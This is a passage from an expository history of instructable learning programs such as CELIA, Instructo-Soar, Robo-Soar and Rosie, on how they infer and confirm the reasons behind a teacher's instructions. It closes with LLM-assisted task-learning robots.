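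### When a recalled goal is wrong

Prediction is a fairly demanding test of an inferred reason because the program must predict the step before observing it. CELIA could detect a wrong prediction as soon as the teacher acted, whereas ODYSSEUS looked for a reason only after the physician had asked a question. But when two goals led to the same action, like the two motives for playing the high losing card in Hearts, a correct prediction could not show which goal the teacher had.

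The program's procedure made a wrong goal more likely to go unnoticed. The program first checked the goal it had predicted, and accepted that goal if the instructor's actions were consistent with it. A goal from a recalled case therefore had an advantage over other goals that fitted the actions equally well.

Two of Redmond's diagnoses of stalling cars show how this could go wrong. In both, the mechanic checks the engine's temperature. The check tests whether the idle speed is too low in the first case, and whether the fuel mixture is too lean (contains too little fuel) in the second. Suppose a new instructor mentions both faults, idle speed last, and then checks the temperature to test the mixture. CELIA would recall the first case and record the check as a test of idle speed.

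The next step may not reveal a mistake about which fault a check was for. In the first diagnosis, the engine was warm, which counted against the idle speed and left the mixture as a possible cause. The mechanic therefore adjusted the mixture, but an instructor who had suspected the mixture from the start would have done so too. If the adjustment cured the stalling, that would show the repair was right but not which fault the check was for.

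The instructor could reveal the error by saying, while reading the gauge, that the mixture was the worry. A later car could also reveal it, if the instructor had already measured the idle speed and found it normal. CELIA would then predict that the instructor would skip the temperature check, and the prediction would fail when the instructor did it anyway. Such cases might be rare. If the two purposes led to different steps in one case out of ten, the chance of seeing no difference in three examples would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

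Even a failed prediction doesn't identify what was wrong. CELIA might respond by changing the weights it used to compare cases. It would then recall the misunderstood case less often, but the case would still contain the wrong goal. A correction from the instructor could also fail to remove an error if CELIA handled contradictions as EDSEL2 did. EDSEL2 gave the instructor's statements priority over its own guesses, but it looked for conflicts only among facts stored under the same component. A guess stored under the carburettor could therefore remain even if a statement stored under the cylinders contradicted it.

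CELIA could ask the instructor questions and get hints in reply. But it asked when it had failed to understand something, so it had no reason to ask when a goal borrowed from an earlier case fitted the step. DISCIPLE checked its analogies with the expert before relying on them, while CELIA relied on a recalled case until something went wrong. For a few of the steps it predicted correctly, CELIA could have checked its understanding by asking what the instructor hoped to find out. A mechanic reading a temperature gauge could have answered in one word, "mixture", while the reason was still fresh.

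## Instructo-Soar: choosing among fallback strategies

Instructo-Soar learned tasks from typed English instructions. When it could not explain an instruction, it could ask the instructor for a reason, put the explanation off, guess the missing knowledge or give up on explaining. It chose among these responses based on the kind of instruction and its place in the conversation, according to Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995).

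Instructo-Soar controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, coloured blocks, an electromagnet, a light and two buttons. It was not quite a learning apprentice, because the instructor was giving a lesson and the robot did the work, but it still had to find out why each step made sense before it could use the step elsewhere. Suppose an instructor tells the robot to block open an office door by picking up a red block and dropping it next to the door. A robot that memorized this would look for a red block every time. In Huffman and Laird's account, the block holds the door because it weighs more than about five pounds, which gives it enough friction with the floor. The right rule therefore ignores the block's colour and includes its weight, which the instructor never mentioned.

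### How the program explained an instruction

Huffman and Laird built the program in Soar, a general framework for intelligent programs. A Soar program chooses one action at a time. If its knowledge does not determine the next action, it has reached an *impasse*, which it treats as a separate problem to solve. It then stores the solution as a rule whose conditions are the features it used to solve that problem. This process, called chunking, is a form of explanation-based learning. Steier, Laird and colleagues report in *Varieties of learning in Soar* (1987) that Soar learned nearly the same concepts as the standard method on several of the examples from Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli's paper.

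Instructo-Soar explained an instruction by simulating it. The simulation began in a state S, applied the instructed step I, continued with whatever the program already knew how to do next, and succeeded if it reached the goal G:

S → I → … → G

If the simulation reached the goal, chunking turned it into a general rule. If not, the program lacked some knowledge, such as an effect of an action or a fact about an object. Huffman and Laird point out that no algorithm can always identify the missing knowledge, and that a failed explanation doesn't show whether the program will learn it later. The conversation often does show this, so the program used it to choose its response.

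| Response | When the program chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the explanation | The instructor was still teaching a new procedure, so the remaining steps and the goal were yet to come | The steps of "Pick up the red block" |
| Induce the missing knowledge | The gap lay in a single action whose intended result was clear | "To turn on the light, push the red button" |
| Ask for further instruction | No other response seemed appropriate | "Never grasp green blocks" |
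| Abandon the explanation and learn a rule directly | The gap could lie in any of several actions, or the instructor would not say more | Picking up a block without knowing when a block counts as held |

### Delay: picking up a block

The instructor says "Pick up the red block", and the program, which has no procedure for this, prompts for instructions. The instructor tells it to move to the yellow table, raise the arm and move it above the block, lower it, close the hand and raise the arm again. The program cannot explain the first step because it has no information about the goal of picking up or the steps that follow, so it memorizes each step as given.

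When the instructor announces that the procedure is finished, the program guesses that the goal includes everything that has changed since the start: the robot is at a table, it is holding the block, and both block and gripper are in the air. It shows this list to the instructor, who can add or remove conditions, for example by saying the robot need not be at the yellow table. Once it has a goal, the program can return to the memorized steps and explain them. It generalizes "Move to the yellow table" to moving to whichever table the object is on, provided the object is small and the gripper is open.

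Huffman and Laird compared two ways of timing these explanations. One version explained the whole sequence immediately after the first run, while the robot stood still for about 11 seconds. Because it had to predict the result of every step in a row, small errors in its knowledge could add up and, more rarely, produce a false success. The other explained one step at a time on later runs, starting from the actual state of the room, and never paused for more than about 2 seconds.

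This second version learned a procedure from the last step backwards, because it could explain a step only if it already had general rules for the rest of the way to the goal. It explained the last step on the second run, the one before it on the third, and so on, so a procedure with N steps needed N runs. Dividing the procedure evenly into H levels of subtasks would reduce this to about H × N^(1/H), which for nine steps and two levels is 2 × 3 = 6. In Huffman and Laird's test, the system took nine runs to learn to move one block to the left of another from a flat list of nine steps, and six runs from a hierarchy less regular than this even division.

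Delaying the explanation keeps the program from settling on a reason before it has received the whole lesson. CELIA predicted each goal in advance, so it could settle on a reason too early. Instructo-Soar still finds the explanation on its own, however, and the instructor approves the goal without seeing the program's reasons for why each step was necessary.

### Induce: the red button

The instructor says, "To turn on the light, push the red button." The robot can push buttons but has no information about what this one does, so in its simulation the light stays off. The gap in the explanation is small because the instruction contains only one action and one purpose. Barbara Di Eugenio found that in 95% of naturally occurring instructions of this form, the action achieved the stated purpose. The program infers that pushing the button turns on the light and asks the instructor to confirm it.

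The program also has to infer when pushing the button will turn on the light. Its heuristic treats objects as relevant if a short chain of relations connects them, and the light and the button are on the same table. It therefore proposes three conditions: the light is off, the light is on the table, and the button is on the table. These leave out the button's colour, so the instructor adds that the button must be red. The new effect completes the explanation, and the program learns to push the red button when its goal is to turn on the light.

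DISCIPLE made a similar guess about pressing a coated ring, but Instructo-Soar had better evidence because the instructor had already stated the purpose. Instructo-Soar's guess about conditions was much weaker. In the published example, the learned rule still requires the light to be on a table, although the table has nothing to do with how the button controls the light. The instructor had no reason to object, since the light was on a table. If somebody later moved it to a shelf, the program would no longer predict that the button would work.

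### Ask: green blocks

When the instructor says "Never grasp green blocks", the program simulates grasping one and finds nothing wrong with the result, so it asks "Why?" If the instructor answers that green blocks are explosive, the program combines this with its existing knowledge that touching an explosive object may set it off, and learns to avoid grasping anything explosive. If it is later told that blue blocks are explosive, it will avoid grasping them without a separate prohibition.

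This response is the most likely of the four to preserve the instructor's reason, because the reason becomes part of the explanation and determines how far the rule extends. Protos also asked for reasons, but it stored them as links between features and diagnoses. Instructo-Soar used the instructor's answer to derive a consequence, which is closer to what KI did with seeds and endosperm.

The instructor can also reply "Trust me." The program then falls back on induction and assumes that holding a green block is itself a bad state to be in. Formally this completes the explanation, but it amounts to saying that the robot must not hold green blocks because holding them is bad. The program learns nothing about blue ones. (Huffman and Laird's general description lists a refusal to explain among the grounds for abandoning explanation. Here the program induces instead, because the order concerned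 only one action.)

### Abandon: a gap that could be anywhere

To test the last response, Huffman and Laird removed the program's knowledge of indirect effects. It could still predict that closing the hand would leave the hand closed, but not that closing it around a block meant holding the block. They then taught it to pick up the red block. Its simulation of the steps ended without a block in the hand, and any of the steps could have caused the failure.

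The program stopped trying to explain the steps and guessed directly when to take each one. It again looked for relations between the objects in the step and the object in the goal, and it assumed that a step is useful only if its main effect has not happened yet. Together these heuristics produced a rule for moving to a table when the robot is not already there and its goal involves a block on that table. The rule covered only blocks, so it missed other small objects, and it included blocks too large for the gripper. An instructor who noticed these mistakes could have corrected them before approving the rule.

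The program also gave up on explaining instructions about situations that had not come up. While teaching the robot to grasp a blue block, the instructor says that if the block is metal, the robot should pick up the magnet. This block is not metal, so there is no point in waiting for the other steps of the magnet method, which the lesson may never include. Such instructions are common. In a record of one student learning to use a flight simulator, Huffman and Laird found that 119 of 508 instructions (23%) concerned hypothetical situations. An apprentice that only watches learns nothing about such situations until they happen.

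### Comparison with fixed responses

Huffman and Laird argued that earlier systems either responded to incomplete explanations in only one way or tried several ways in a fixed order. PET, an earlier learning program by Porter and Dennis Kibler, delayed its explanations. SIERRA, the subtraction program, filled gaps by induction over several examples. Michael Pazzani's OCCAM first tried to fill a gap with a naive theory of causes and, if that failed, looked for correlations. By the same standard, Protos followed a set sequence of questions and ODYSSEUS always repaired its medical knowledge automatically.

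The comparison is fair as a description, but several of those programs had much less information for choosing a strategy. Instructo-Soar could identify which gaps were small largely because its instructor's sentences stated purposes and conditions. The physician whom ODYSSEUS watched did not introduce questions with phrases like "to find out whether it's a tumour".

Huffman and Laird decided in advance which response the program would use for each kind of instruction, rather than having it weigh up each response's likely success. That seems sensible, but they did not compare the program with a version that always asked, or one that always tried the responses in the same order. Such a test would have shown how many questions the program avoided by choosing among responses, and whether it learned worse rules as a result.

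### Earlier Soar programs that took advice

Instructo-Soar could add to its knowledge but could not correct anything false in it. In the preceding years, Laird and other Soar researchers had worked on using a person's advice, including to correct errors.

*Learning General Search Control from Outside Guidance* (Golding, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) described a program that solved simple algebraic equations. When it could not decide which operation to apply, it asked for help. A person could name the operation or give the program an easier equation that illustrated the same principle. According to Steier and colleagues, the program verified direct advice before learning from it, which protected it from bad advice. Like LEAP's proofs, this check did not show why the adviser preferred that operation.

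*Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, by Laird, Yager and colleagues, describes a robot arm working from an incorrect theory. Its program, Robo-Soar, had learned to pick up cubes and line them up. The researchers then gave it a triangular prism, which the gripper could hold only by its vertical faces. Through the overhead camera, the prism looked like a cube with a line down the middle. The arm gripped the sloping sides and failed to lift the prism. Because its internal simulation still predicted success, it would have kept trying indefinitely.

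The researchers added a general recovery procedure. Once the program detected that the block was still on the table, it stopped relying on its own predictions and reconsidered every decision with a person's help. The person pointed out the features that mattered, the directions of the gripper and the line, and indicated that approaching the block was a mistake when the two differed. Robo-Soar learned to rotate the gripper first.

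The person had told the robot what to look at but not why. Laird and colleagues considered giving the robot a theory of inclined planes, grippers and friction, but thought that such knowledge was often hard to obtain and that it would be hard to know how much was needed. The resulting rule is about a line in an image, so the robot might rotate its gripper to suit a stripe painted on an ordinary cube. *Correcting and extending domain knowledge using outside guidance* (1990) presents the approach as a general technique that needs no learning mechanism besides chunking.

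### What the demonstrations covered

Huffman and Laird listed 11 requirements for a program that people could teach flexibly, and judged that Instructo-Soar met seven of them at least in part. They counted 18 distinct abilities in the program, including learning new procedures, extending old ones, learning what actions do and avoiding forbidden actions. A single scenario of 100 instructions demonstrated 17 of these abilities. The program learned about 4,700 rules during the scenario, although some only recorded the content of the sentences it read.

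Because Instructo-Soar could ask how to carry out any command it did not recognize, the instructor could divide a task into subtasks in any way and teach each one when it came up. Huffman and Laird calculated that this allowed more than 100 sequences of instructions for teaching a procedure of six basic actions, and more than 400 for one of seven.

This is good evidence of breadth, which was the aim, but Huffman and Laird wrote both the requirements and the scenario, so it is limited evidence of how the program would cope with other teachers. The simulated robot had perfect perception, and its actions never failed by accident. The scenario tested whether the program had understood the reasons for its instructions only where a wrong reason would have led to a wrong action.

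Instructo-Soar defined each procedure by the state it produced, so nobody could teach the robot to dance, because dancing leaves the room as it was. It also decided on each step separately and could not apply a condition to a whole procedure, so it could not follow an instruction to go to another room without walking on the carpet. A program that represents procedures this way cannot record an expert's concern for how a task is done.

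### Which guesses the instructor checked

Huffman and Laird write that whenever the program tried to induce new knowledge, it asked the instructor for verification before storing it, but their own examples include an exception.

| What the program guessed | Rule of thumb | Did the instructor confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of a new procedure | Everything that changed between start and finish | Yes |
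| An unknown effect of an action, and when it occurs | The action achieves its stated purpose, and connected objects matter | Yes |
| When to take a step the program could not explain | Connected objects matter, and the step's effect has not happened yet | Yes |
| Why an action is forbidden, after "Trust me" | All the features of the imagined result together make it bad | No |

Huffman and Laird skipped the check after "Trust me" because the guess was so cautious, forbidding only what the instructor had forbidden. That made it fairly safe, but it was still an unchecked substitute. If the instructor had later said that green blocks with safety signs were fine, Instructo-Soar could not have used the exception, because it had no way to recover from an overly broad rule.

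The program left a larger group of reasons unchecked because it found them without difficulty. It asked questions when it reached an impasse, whereas LEAP and DISCIPLE, as Huffman and Laird describe them, asked the user to verify or alter each step of their reasoning. Asking only at an impasse spares the instructor many questions, and the program needs less help as it learns. But Huffman and Laird acknowledge that some gaps in knowledge never cause an impasse, for example when the robot does something correctly but inefficiently. A wrong reason can also fail to cause one. Suppose the instructor in the office door example chose a red block so that nobody would trip over it. The program would find that the block was heavy enough, complete its explanation and drop the colour from the rule, so it might later prop the door open with a grey object that people could trip over.

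Instructo-Soar also left preferences unexplained. If it had learned to pick up a small metal block both with the magnet and directly with the gripper, it asked the instructor which method to use. It could explain why the chosen method worked but not why it was better, and from then on it preferred that method in similar situations. LEAP likewise could explain why a circuit was correct but not why it was better than another correct circuit.

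Huffman and Laird wanted the next generation of these programs to require less confirmation, since human students seem to jump to conclusions and correct them later. Douglas Pearson and Huffman had already built a version that did this in 1995. It corrected an overly broad inference when an action failed unexpectedly. This works well for errors about buttons and blocks, but a wrong reason that leads to successful actions would never trigger a correction.

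### Rosie asks for the goal first

Rosie, a later Soar program that controlled a real robot arm, asked for the goal of a new task before doing anything. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) describes a table-top kitchen with foam blocks, a pantry, a stove and a garbage area. When the instructor says "Store the red cylinder", Rosie asks for the goal, and the instructor answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed.

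Rosie then simulates its possible actions a few steps ahead to search for a way to reach that goal. If it finds none, it asks what to do next, and the instructor tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry. Afterwards, Rosie explains each instruction by showing how it leads to the goal. It learns, for instance, to close the pantry once the object is inside. Mohan and Laird taught it seven tasks, including storing, cooking and stacking. They ran the reported experiments in simulation and repeated a sample on the real arm with consistent results.

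Instructo-Soar inferred the goal from what changed and then asked the instructor to approve it, so its goal was a confirmed reason. With Rosie, the instructor stated the reason before seeing any suggestion from the program. This is an improvement, because an instructor looking at a list of changes can easily leave in one that does not matter.

Rosie's search had the opposite effect, because it let the program find its own way to the goal. Suppose the instructor would always pick up the food before opening the pantry, to keep the cool air in. If Rosie finds a plan that opens the pantry first, the plan still reaches the stated goal, so Rosie does not ask about the order. A teacher has fewer chances to mention such considerations when the robot needs less help.

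By the time of Laird, Mohan and colleagues' *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, Rosie could learn more than forty simple games and puzzles, as well as household and navigation tasks. It also asked about words it did not know. For "red", it would ask the instructor to show it red objects.

Laird and colleagues add that some tasks are better taught as procedures, with no explicit goal. Few people could work out how to bake a four-layer key lime cake, or explain what each step does chemically, but most can follow the recipe. An agent that learns this way assumes that the right steps will produce the right result. It avoids bad guesses about the reason for each step, but it has no basis for adapting the recipe if an ingredient is missing.

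### Language models that fill the gap

Large language models learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, including much that researchers once had to write into a domain theory or get from an instructor. Laird's group began to use them as another source of knowledge for robots that learn tasks. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated office robot that learned a new task in one attempt by combining human instruction, search, interaction with its environment and responses from a language model.

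Their later system, STARS, relied on the model much more heavily. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, started from the problem that careful wording alone does not get a language model to provide knowledge that suits a particular robot in a particular place. STARS therefore retrieved a range of answers and evaluated them itself before using one. When tidying a kitchen, for example, it could get several suggestions for where to put a mug and discard any that made no sense in that kitchen.

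Without a person's help, the agent completed between 77% and 94% of its tasks after a single attempt at learning. When a person oversaw it, for instance by indicating a preference, it completed 100%. The person mostly had to confirm or reject suggestions the agent had already vetted, instead of explaining in sentences what to do.

These are strong results for one-shot learning, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones that produced them. But without oversight, the agent learns its own unchecked substitute for the missing reason, whereas with oversight it learns a confirmed one, much as DISCIPLE did. The figures measure completed tasks, not whether the model's suggestions matched what the user would have said if asked first. A user who normally hangs the mug on a hook might accept a suggestion to put it in the cupboard because the cupboard is good enough. Vetting makes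 this more likely, since it removes the silly suggestions that the user would have rejected, perhaps explaining why.

Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, outline a similar division of labour for a robot cook. A Soar agent would control the robot and accumulate knowledge of a particular kitchen. A language model would translate what people say and supply common sense, which the agent would check against what it knew about the situation. The agent could also ask the person to confirm a new fact or a course of action before relying on it. Lindes and Skiker leave knowledge of a task's purpose to the human, who knows what he or she wants.

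This was a design, not yet a working robot. Lindes and Skiker tested parts of it in three small ChatGPT experiments on language understanding, such as working out which drawer a person means. Lindes's research group was building a related robot system in simulation, but had done little by August 2025 to connect it to a language model.

Such a robot will have to decide when to ask, and the examples from Instructo-Soar suggest when it should. Closing a hand around a block means holding it, whoever is teaching, so a language model can safely supply that fact. But perhaps only the person who ordered the robot never to grasp green blocks knows the reason. A model could suggest that the paint is wet, that the blocks are fragile or that they belong to somebody else, and any of these would complete the explanation. If the robot accepted the wet paint as the reason, it would start picking up green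 blocks as soon as they looked dry.
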